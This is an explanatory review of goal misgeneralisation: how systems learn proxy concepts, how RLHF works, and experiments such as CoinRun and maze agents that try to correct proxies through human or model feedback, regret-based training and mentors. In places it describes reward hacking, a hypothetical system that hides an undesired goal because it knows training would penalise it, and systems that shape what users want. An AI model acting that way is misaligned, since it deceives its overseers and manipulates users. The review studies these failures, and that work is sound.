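# Can human feedback correct AI systems that learn the wrong concept?

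## What a proxy concept is and how human feedback could correct it

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter this way, a programmer doesn't write a definition of spam. She collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and an algorithm adjusts the filter's parameters (its internal numbers) until its output matches the sorting. But matching these examples doesn't determine how the filter will treat other messages. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that infinitely many functions match the training data but diverge elsewhere, and that inductive biases determine which of them a system learns. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn some solutions over others, and it comes from factors such as the design of the network, the training algorithm and the order of the data.

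The *intended concept* is what the designers want a system to track or pursue. A *proxy concept* is a different concept that matches it on the training data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. *Misgeneralisation* occurs when a system behaves competently in new situations but follows a proxy. For example, if the coin in a video game always sits against the right-hand wall during training, an agent trained to collect it may later run past a coin in the middle of the level and stop at the wall. Often this is only a nuisance. An *unsafe proxy* is one that leads to harm where it differs from the intended concept.

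People usually know which of the two concepts they meant, so their feedback could correct a system that has learned the proxy. They judge what the system does, and training on their judgements pushes it to apply the concept as they would. But a judgement helps only when the proxy would have led to a different one, which never happens on ordinary training cases.

### Two goals that fit the same training

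The clearest formal account comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure with two reward functions: $R$, the one the designers trained on, and $R'$, the one the agent appears to maximise after the shift. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write this out with a set of training environments $E$ and a set of new ones $E'$. Let $\pi^R$ be a policy that maximises expected $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if there is some $R'$ such that

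$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}, \qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}.$$

So the agent's behaviour is consistent with maximising either $R$ or $R'$ in training, but only $R'$ in the new environments. In the game, $R$ is 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and $R'$ is 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. The two rewards are identical as long as the coin is at that end.

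This definition compares only the best policies under each reward. Two rewards can share a best policy but rank two flawed attempts differently, so a person could distinguish the rewards by comparing those attempts. A proxy concept in the sense above is harder to correct, because it agrees with the intended concept on everything in the training data, including failures.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the 2022 definition formalizes goal-directedness but not "low reward". Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply a threshold. They call a level (one configuration of the game) non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and $C$-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable true reward. They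 observe that training on non-distinguishing levels never gives a signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy. Outside games, the equivalent of a distinguishing level is a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which the intended concept and the proxy give different verdicts.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for learning such a proxy. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and the proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They consider both conditions weak, since almost every real task meets them. Whether a system learns the proxy then depends on whether it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it uses simpler features or brings reward more often during the task.

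### Neither incompetence nor a wrong reward

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that gets reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of competence. In another, they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed this bot and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included that reward. It therefore scored worse than an agent that does nothing or moves at random, which usually scores 0 or 1.

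The reward in this experiment was correct throughout. That sets misgeneralisation apart from *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the mistake. A cleaning robot that earned a point for each item it put in the bin, and so kept emptying the bin to start again, would be gaming its specification. The obvious repair there is a better reward. A better reward does nothing for the sphere-visiting agent, whose training contained no situation in which following the bot was a bad idea. (Shah and colleagues add a condition that the earlier definition lacks: the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, or nearly so. Otherwise they count the failure as one of capability.)

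This distinction is clear when a programmer writes the reward by hand, but much less so when a machine learns the reward from people.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to score well on a model of human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the deep-learning version for video games and simulated robots. They had in mind tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a reward for it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF at OpenAI to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

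About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The developers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, which gave them a reasonable starting model.

**Preference comparisons.** *Raters* are the people whose judgements become training data. A *preference comparison* is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs or behaviours. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and let them declare a tie or decline to compare. The InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons.

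**The reward model.** The developers then trained a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$, to predict these choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

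Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training lowers the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons. A reward model that gave the rater's actual choice a 90% chance incurs a loss of about 0.11 on that pair, and one that gave it 10% incurs a loss of about 2.3, so confident errors cost the most.

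**Reinforcement learning.** Finally the score becomes the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has drifted from the second in the answers it tends to give. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a system that optimises hard against an imperfect score finds its weak spots.

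The solution to this objective gives each answer its probability under the starting model times $e^{r/\tau}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to that answer are multiplied by 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. The penalty therefore controls how much a flaw in the reward model can change the system's answers, but it doesn't remove the flaw. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, doesn't remove it either, because it uses the same data and the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

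The method clearly teaches models to produce outputs that raters prefer. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of equal size about 85% of the time, and they also preferred a version more than 100 times smaller to full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the result carried over to other people. Their reward models predicted the choices of held-out raters 69.6% of the time, only slightly less than the 72.4% for raters from the training group. But the main evaluation used prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so a model that had learned a proxy would do as well on it as one that had learned the intended concept. The model did handle code and non-English instructions well in some informal tests, though both were rare in the feedback data.

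A learned reward model can suffer from both kinds of failure. It is a trained network, so it can misgeneralise. For example, if the answers that raters preferred for their accuracy were also longer, the reward model might score length instead. The language model is then trained with that score as its reward, so the reward model's error becomes a wrong specification that the language model can game. The raters' choices may also be wrong, and the language model may misgeneralise even when the reward model is correct.

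In practice it can be hard to tell which of these happened. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as a case of misgeneralisation. In their account, the intended goal was to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model learned to be informative even when that does harm. Yet Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, prioritised helpfulness while collecting training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The feedback may have rewarded some of the harmful behaviour, so the classification seems doubtful.

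### Why more of the same feedback does not help

Suppose two reward functions, $R$ for the intended concept and $R'$ for the proxy, assign the same score difference to every pair of behaviours the raters see. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater chooses one behaviour over the other depends only on that difference. Both functions therefore give every choice the same probability and have the same training loss, no matter how many such comparisons are collected.

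Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a comparison reveals about a reward model, and it leads to the same conclusion. If a reward is a weighted sum of two features, "reached the coin" and "reached the wall", and the two always occur together in training, then any two training runs differ in both features or in neither. The comparisons therefore determine the sum of the two weights but give no information about how it is divided between the coin and the wall.

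For example, suppose the system has learned either the intended concept or the wall, and its inductive bias favours the wall, so the odds of the intended concept to the wall are 1:9. Raters give the wrong answer 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds by its probability under the intended concept divided by its probability under the wall.

On an ordinary comparison, both hypotheses imply the same correct answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 if the rater gives that answer and 0.1/0.1 if the rater makes a mistake, so the odds don't change in either case. On a comparison that distinguishes the hypotheses, such as one between a run that takes the coin and a run that passes it on the way to the wall, the answer "coin" has probability 0.9 if the intended concept is right and 0.1 if the proxy is, so that answer multiplies the odds in favor of the intended concept by 9.

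| Feedback so far | Odds, intended : proxy | Probability of intended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:9 | 10% |
| Any number of ordinary comparisons | 1:9 | 10% |
| One correct answer on a distinguishing case | 1:1 | 50% |
| Two | 9:1 | 90% |
| Three | 81:1 | 98.8% |

Three well-chosen questions do what a million ordinary ones cannot. But the example is generous in several respects.

The assumed 10% error rate may be too low. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and raters erred independently, that would mean an error rate near 16%, and each correct answer would multiply the odds by about 5 instead of 9. Whether raters err independently matters more than how often they err. If most raters make the same mistake on the cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended concept, their answers shift the odds toward the proxy,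 and asking more raters shifts the odds further.

There are also more hypotheses to consider. An agent that runs to the wall might be responding to rightward movement, the end of the level, or any tall vertical surface. A comparison that rules out one proxy may not rule out the others, so each proxy needs its own case that distinguishes it from the intended concept.

Last, neural networks do not apply Bayes' rule, and a few decisive examples can have too little effect when ordinary ones far outnumber them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning. Training never finds the exact optimum, so they count it as successful if the policy's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as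 a success. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, such a policy loses at most 0.001 in average reward, which is easy to miss. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

### Three routes for feedback

There are three main proposals for correcting a proxy concept if ordinary verdicts cannot. The arithmetic above helps to show where each would take effect.

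One method is to **ask a person about cases where the candidate concepts differ**. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, software uses unlabelled scenes from the new levels to construct two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. It can then show a person one high-scoring image for each, and a single choice between the two images settles which reward the designers meant.

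It is hard to find such cases without already knowing the proxy. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. A more basic problem is that models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same proxy, in which case their predictions won't differ. The information formula in Liu and colleagues has a related weakness, because it gives little weight to a comparison when the current reward model is nearly certain of the outcome. If the reward model were confidently wrong about the wall, the formula would rank the coin-against-wall question near the bottom.

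Even a well-chosen test case helps only if the feedback on it is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in the distinguishing levels, but concede that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) raise a more worrying but so far hypothetical possibility, that a system with an undesired goal could be capable enough to know it will be penalised for showing that goal. Such a system would behave exactly like the intended one throughout training. A distinguishing case would expose the system only if it failed to recognise the case as part of training.

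Another method is to collect raters' reasons as well as their verdicts. On an ordinary level, "the left clip is better" fits the coin and the wall equally well, but adding "because it got the coin" favors the coin. If raters who care about the coin give that reason nine times as often as raters who care about the wall would, it shifts the odds toward the coin as much as a correct answer on a case that distinguishes the two, without anyone having to find such a case.

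InstructGPT's raters partly did this. Besides rating overall quality from 1 to 7, they marked whether an answer failed to follow the instruction, made up facts, gave harmful advice and so on. The researchers used these labels to evaluate the models, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. Raters can also give reasons only for what they can see or work out. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the label "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

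The remaining route is to **reshape the system's concepts** so that it learns the intended one more easily. In the worked example, this changes the starting odds of 1:9 without changing the evidence. Raising them to 1:1 has the same effect as one correct answer on a distinguishing case, but the benefit could extend to cases nobody thought to ask about. Google DeepMind (2025) describes work of this kind on image models, which may identify hundreds of makes of car and still fail to capture what a car and an aeroplane have in common. The accompanying *Nature* paper, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), reports that models reorganised to match human judgements also became more robust under distribution shift. How much this helps with a given proxy depends on whether the way humans group things favours the intended concept over that proxy.

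### Human-like is not the same as safe

All three routes aim at *human-like generalisation*, which means extending a concept to new cases as people would. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "generalisation": the process of forming a concept from examples, the resulting concept or rule, and its application to new data. People tend to form sparse abstractions from a few examples, using common sense and causal reasoning, whereas statistical systems extract correlations from a great many examples. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and machines can work together as long as their results agree, even if their processes differ. This is why it makes sense for people to give feedback by judging a system's outputs.

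They also observe that people can put at least part of a concept into words even when most of their knowledge of it is implicit, which gives some support to collecting reasons. But people can apply concepts differently in different contexts. In a classic study they cite, people might call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether the context suggested soup or flowers.

A system that agrees with people is not necessarily safe. People overgeneralise too, and Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example. A system that applied "trustworthy applicant" to new cases exactly as its raters do would reproduce their prejudices. Human intentions are also not always well formed or stable, and information from an AI system can change them, so a system might come to match its users partly by altering what they want. A system may also match only some people. Ouyang and colleagues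 state that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with "human values" in general. Langosco and colleagues use humans to illustrate proxy goals, since evolution selected for descendants but people pursue food and love.

Conversely, safe behaviour may not require a system to find the human concept exactly. One open problem on AISI's agenda is to determine when the true reward can be identified from sparse labels such as preference comparisons. Where it can't, AISI asks whether one could still recover upper and lower bounds on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. An agent that stayed within such bounds might refuse to do things that any sensible person would do, making it less human-like but quite possibly safer.

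## Game-playing agents that seek the wall instead of the coin

The agent that runs past the coin comes from a real experiment, and several groups have since tried to fix it. The game is a good first test of human feedback because the raters' job is easy. Everyone agrees that the coin is the goal, and anyone can see from a picture whether the agent has reached it, so if feedback fails here, the reason is not confused or careless raters.

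### What the agents learned

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent starts at the left of a level, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave it a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end, and then tested it on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

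The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain misgeneralisation, and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent with a permeable end wall, and in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This suggests that the agent had learned a slightly different proxy, to move right, and that the wall had merely been stopping it.

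PPO, the algorithm that trained the agent, has two parts: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and whose estimates guide the actor's training. The critic did favour the wall. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and across 950 images, whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate. One training run with one correct reward had therefore produced two different proxies. Improving only the estimate of reward may not be enough, because the actor can still learn something else from it.

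Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a second game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still ran to the corner.

In another version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, so the agent couldn't rely on position to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so it generalised by colour. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the designers meant by "yellow line", and nothing in training made that clear. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on a wider range of coloured shapes and found that shape usually counted for more than colour. Designers evidently can't rely on a general rule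 to predict which of two features an agent will learn.

### How often the coin has to move

The simplest fix is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed far fewer coins at test, and doing so in more levels helped further. No person had to judge the agents' behavior, since an agent that ran past a moved coin got no reward.

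The maze needed more variation. The researchers varied the cheese's position within a region at the upper right, and enlarged the region from size 1 (always the corner itself) to size 16. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner is still a good way to start when the cheese is never far from it, so training barely penalises the proxy.

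Abdel Sadek and colleagues built similar maze games to test what share of levels must distinguish the goal from the proxy to prevent misgeneralisation. When the cheese was usually in one corner, standard training on random levels misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish. There, about 1% of distinguishing levels was enough, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

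These results all depend on the designers knowing what to vary and on the correct reward being available in the altered levels. Each fix below is meant to work without at least one of these conditions.

### One question about two pictures

Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent new levels without any rewards in them. They first trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues, and then applied an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The procedure was as follows:

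1. The agent moved mostly rightwards through 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and the software stored the images from the first 50 time steps.
2. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training to construct its two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to the right-hand end and the coin.
3. A person chose between the candidates by picking one of two images.
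4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

They also tested a "prudent" version that maximised the average of the two candidates without asking the question. The baseline policy switched at random between three rightward moves. They tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Coins reached | Lead over baseline, in points |
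|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is high because many coins lie in the path of any agent that moves right. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and took the coin.

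The human answer accounts for only half of ACE's improvement over the standard agent. ACE gained 6.29 points without it and another 6.28 with it, so much of the improvement comes from separating the two concepts before anyone judges them. But averaging the candidates is a worse fallback than this result suggests. Running to the right as well as collecting a coin does little harm, but if one candidate were an unsafe proxy, the agent would give half its weight to a harmful goal.

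Armstrong and colleagues' claim that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment is true only of the prudent version. The better version received one bit, because the person's choice indicated which situations in the new levels deserve reward.

It is unclear how much of the proxy remained. The best agent still missed 28% of the coins, and the paper doesn't separate the levels where it died from those where it survived but didn't collect the coin. It also doesn't give a score for an agent trained with the true reward on levels with moved coins, which would show how much better an agent could be expected to do.

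A more serious limitation is that ACE is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues describe its inputs and outputs, but not how it turns images into two reward functions, and they report results for only one game, CoinRun. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ACE finds the intended concept reliably or happened to find it here. The person's feedback could work only because one of the two candidates was correct. "Reach the wall" and "keep moving right" would also have fitted the training data, as the permeable wall shows, and if ACE had produced that pair, no answer from the person could have led the agent to the coin.

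Published methods of the same family give some idea of when this might happen. They train several models to fit the same labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested such methods on images and found that they depend heavily on the make-up of the unlabelled set. One, DivDis, recovered both the true rule and the spurious one when the two were uncorrelated in the unlabelled images, but missed the true rule when they were inversely correlated. The more the unlabelled images resembled the training images, the less any such method could learn from them.

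In all 50 of ACE's levels, the coin was placed at random. A developer who doesn't know which new situations matter might collect mostly ordinary ones, which would give an algorithm like ACE very little useful data.

### Correct feedback that never reaches the agent

People are slow and expensive, so one might use a language model to search for revealing levels and judge them. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo in the cheese maze. They paused the agent's training after two thirds of its 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 sample runs, and asked it in which settings the mouse might fail to reach the cheese.

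In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The prompt had already explained that training had gone well and that the worry was generalisation. A sample answer lists eight possible weaknesses, including moving walls, irregular mazes and fake cheeses. The researchers acted on the one about the cheese's location, a problem they had set up themselves. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could include the right problem in a list, but not that it could pick it out from the others.

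They then ran the agent in mazes with cheese anywhere, recorded 158 runs, and formed 1,800 pairs from them. GPT-4 judged which run in each pair was better. It chose the second run more often (56% of the time, against 43% for the first), so the researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping the order, and averaged the answers. They fitted a reward model to these preferences, and the agent finished its training in the *original* mazes with the reward model's score replacing the game's reward.

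GPT-4 was a mediocre judge. In a separate check of 100 runs, half of them successful, it correctly judged whether the mouse had reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, and those it solved needed at most three moves. Nait El Barj and Sautory find this promising for supervising AI systems, since a judge apparently needn't be able to do the task. But a few lines of code could check whether a list of coordinates ends at the cheese, so the maze probably makes judging look easier, relative to doing, than it usually is.

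The feedback helped in some settings. For cheese regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, the agent given feedback scored higher in the random-cheese test than an agent trained throughout on the game's own reward. The gain was largest at size 4. The gap narrowed for large regions because the ordinary agent learned to generalise there without feedback.

At size 1 the method made no difference, and better judgements wouldn't have changed that. The agent trained only in mazes where the corner held the cheese, so it never ran to an empty corner, and even a perfect reward model would never have penalised it for doing so. With a larger region, the cheese was sometimes a little way from the corner, so the reward model could penalise the agent for running to the corner instead. But when the researchers gave the agent an equal mix of the reward model's score and the game's reward, it did not improve with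 regions smaller than 4, apparently because the game's reward outweighed the occasional penalties.

Both the human feedback and the agent's own training have to include cases that distinguish getting the coin from reaching the wall. If the agent's training lacks them, a correct reward model won't change what the agent learns.

Nait El Barj and Sautory describe their protocol as zero-shot, meaning that the agent does not see the test environment during training, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The agent's parameters didn't change while it ran in the mazes with randomly placed cheese, but those runs supplied all the training data for the reward model that then trained the agent. The cheese was placed the same way in those mazes as in the test mazes, so the agent indirectly received information about the new distribution, while the agent it was compared with received none.

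A fairer control would be an agent that received the game's true reward in those same 158 mazes. The researchers leave this out because they assume nobody can obtain the reward in new mazes. That assumption is reasonable for modeling tasks for which no one can write a reward, but without this control, the results don't show how much of the gain came from GPT-4's preferences and how much came from having data on mazes where the cheese had moved.

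### Asking for help after the mistake

Sometimes developers have no examples of the new situations, but an agent could still ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Instead of a human mentor, they used an expert policy, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent could ask for help at any time step, and the expert's move would then replace its own. The expert's help should be almost ideal, so the experiment mostly tests whether the agent asks at the right time.

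The researchers first tried using the agent's uncertainty to decide when it should request help. The agent assigns a probability to each possible move, and similar probabilities across moves suggest that it is uncertain. They tested five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels. One, for instance, triggered a request whenever the highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of its values in training. With every measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when requests were rare.

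Yet the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It made few requests when it met a coin in the middle of a level, even though that never happened in training. This makes sense because the agent has learned to move right, so it becomes uncertain only at the wall, where moving right stops working. Uncertainty measured this way can show that the agent doesn't know how to pursue its goal, but not that the goal is wrong.

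Trinh and colleagues next tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which fits the smallest possible sphere around training data and treats anything far from its centre as unusual. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. But a control in which the agent requested help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did about as well as the detector and significantly outperformed all the uncertainty measures. They suspect that random requests do well because they are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

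Much better timing was possible. The researchers trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins to decide when the expert should take over. (They don't propose this as a real method, since it requires access to the test levels.) Both controllers did far better than every other approach. They differed in what they could observe:

| What the controller observed | Requests with a coin present | Requests without a coin |
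|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that received the screen image called the expert when a coin appeared. The controller that received only the agent's internal representation called the expert mostly near ledges. Many coins in these levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a controller that could not tell where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The agent never needed to represent it, because in training it could collect every reward without distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

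"At all" is probably too strong. The coin's position would have helped the controller, which evidently didn't find it, but the controller received input only from a late layer of the network, close to the choice of move. Earlier layers might contain information that this one lacks. Training a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from each layer would be a more direct test, but the researchers don't report one. Two results from Langosco and colleagues also suggest that similar agents register the coin slightly. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than a policy to which the coin was invisible. The coin also occasionally showed up in maps of which pixels affected the critic's estimate, though less than the wall did.

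The evidence from the maze points the other way. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained and found several internal channels that track the cheese, even though the agent often goes to the corner instead. A difference in training may explain this. The cheese's position varied within a 5-by-5-square region, so its exact location affected the reward, whereas the coin was always next to the wall. If that is the explanation, requests based on an agent's internal state will be least reliable where the proxy and the intended concept coincided perfectly in training, which is also where the agent most needs help.

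The same four researchers later built a larger benchmark. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand over control and when it should take it back. They trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and the policies these methods found were still substantially worse than the best possible ones.

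One difficulty is that developers have to choose a policy without access to the expert or the test levels. Danesh and colleagues worked around this by simulating the situation on the training levels, with the fully trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the novice. This worked well enough that they attribute the remaining gap to the simple kind of policy all the methods used.

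Even perfectly timed help would not correct the proxy in the mentor experiment, because the agent carries out the expert's move without learning from it. It therefore needs the same help on the next level. Trinh and colleagues leave agents that learn from the expert's advice to future work.

### Searching for levels that expose the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use no human feedback. Their method looks for the revealing levels during training and makes the agent practise on them. It relies on *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the best anyone could get there. For a policy $\pi$, a level $\theta$ and the true reward $R$,

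$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^R$ is the expected total reward, discounted so that later rewards count for less. Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy that does best against an adversary, which picks whatever mix of levels $\Lambda$ makes the policy's regret largest:

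$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\Lambda}\; G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner may lose too little reward on average for standard training to correct it, but its regret is high in the few mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary will keep selecting those mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment, for any shift to other levels in the same space. This holds however rare those levels were in the original mix. The guarantee assumes an ideal adversary that can choose any level, but real algorithms have to find the levels first.

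The two algorithms tested keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those. PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn at random, while ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, both prevented misgeneralisation when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Standard training needed roughly 10%.

When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, neither method could do much, but a version of ACCEL whose edits could create such levels still worked. Somebody still has to design a space of levels, or a set of edits, that lets the coin or the cheese move. This is a milder form of the requirement that Langosco and colleagues faced when they moved the coin.

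The method also failed in Keys and Chests, a game Langosco and colleagues had used earlier. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting as many keys as possible is a good proxy for opening chests when keys are scarce in training, but if keys are later plentiful, the agent wastes time gathering ones it can't use. ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate regret from experience.

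The reason is that regret depends on the best achievable score in a level, which the algorithm estimated from the agent's highest score there so far. With few chests, the agent seldom scored well by chance, so the estimates were misleading and the adversary chose the wrong levels. When the researchers calculated the best score exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three of their games, for every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tried. That calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

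Minimax regret looks like the most general of these repairs, and it comes with a proof, but it would still need human judgement when the reward can't be programmed. A game supplies the correct reward automatically, but in those other tasks people would have to provide it for the unusual cases that the adversary selects. If a learned reward model overrated some bad behaviour in a strange level, the agent would appear to have high regret for not behaving badly, and the adversary would train it on that level.

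Still, the two approaches have different strengths. The regret-based approach can find cases that no one thought to ask about. ACE used only one question, which suggests that little feedback may be enough once someone has found a good case. None of these experiments combines the two approaches.

### What later training leaves in place

ACE and the GPT-4 feedback method both further train an agent that has already learned the proxy. Brown and Young studied how such training affects an agent's old goal. They trained agents for 3 million steps to reach an object of one colour and shape in a small maze. Most of the agents then trained for another 3 million steps on a different object. To test all 108 agents, they put each one in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

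The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, although training had never required them to choose. A single score for each object was enough to predict, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which of the two the agent would reach more often. Agents also continued to favour the colour and shape of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal had neither.

The results are more worrying for attempts at correction when the two goals shared a feature. For example, an agent that learned to reach a red cross and then a red ring came to prefer red more strongly, and it learned to value rings much less than it otherwise would have. By analogy, suppose developers try to teach a rightward-moving agent about coins by training it on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Moving right already earns the reward, so the extra training could strengthen that tendency and teach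 the agent little about the coin. Training on levels with the coin elsewhere should work better, but the old tendency may persist to some degree. These are tiny networks with very simple goals, so it would be rash to assume that large language models behave the same way, though developers also train those in successive stages.

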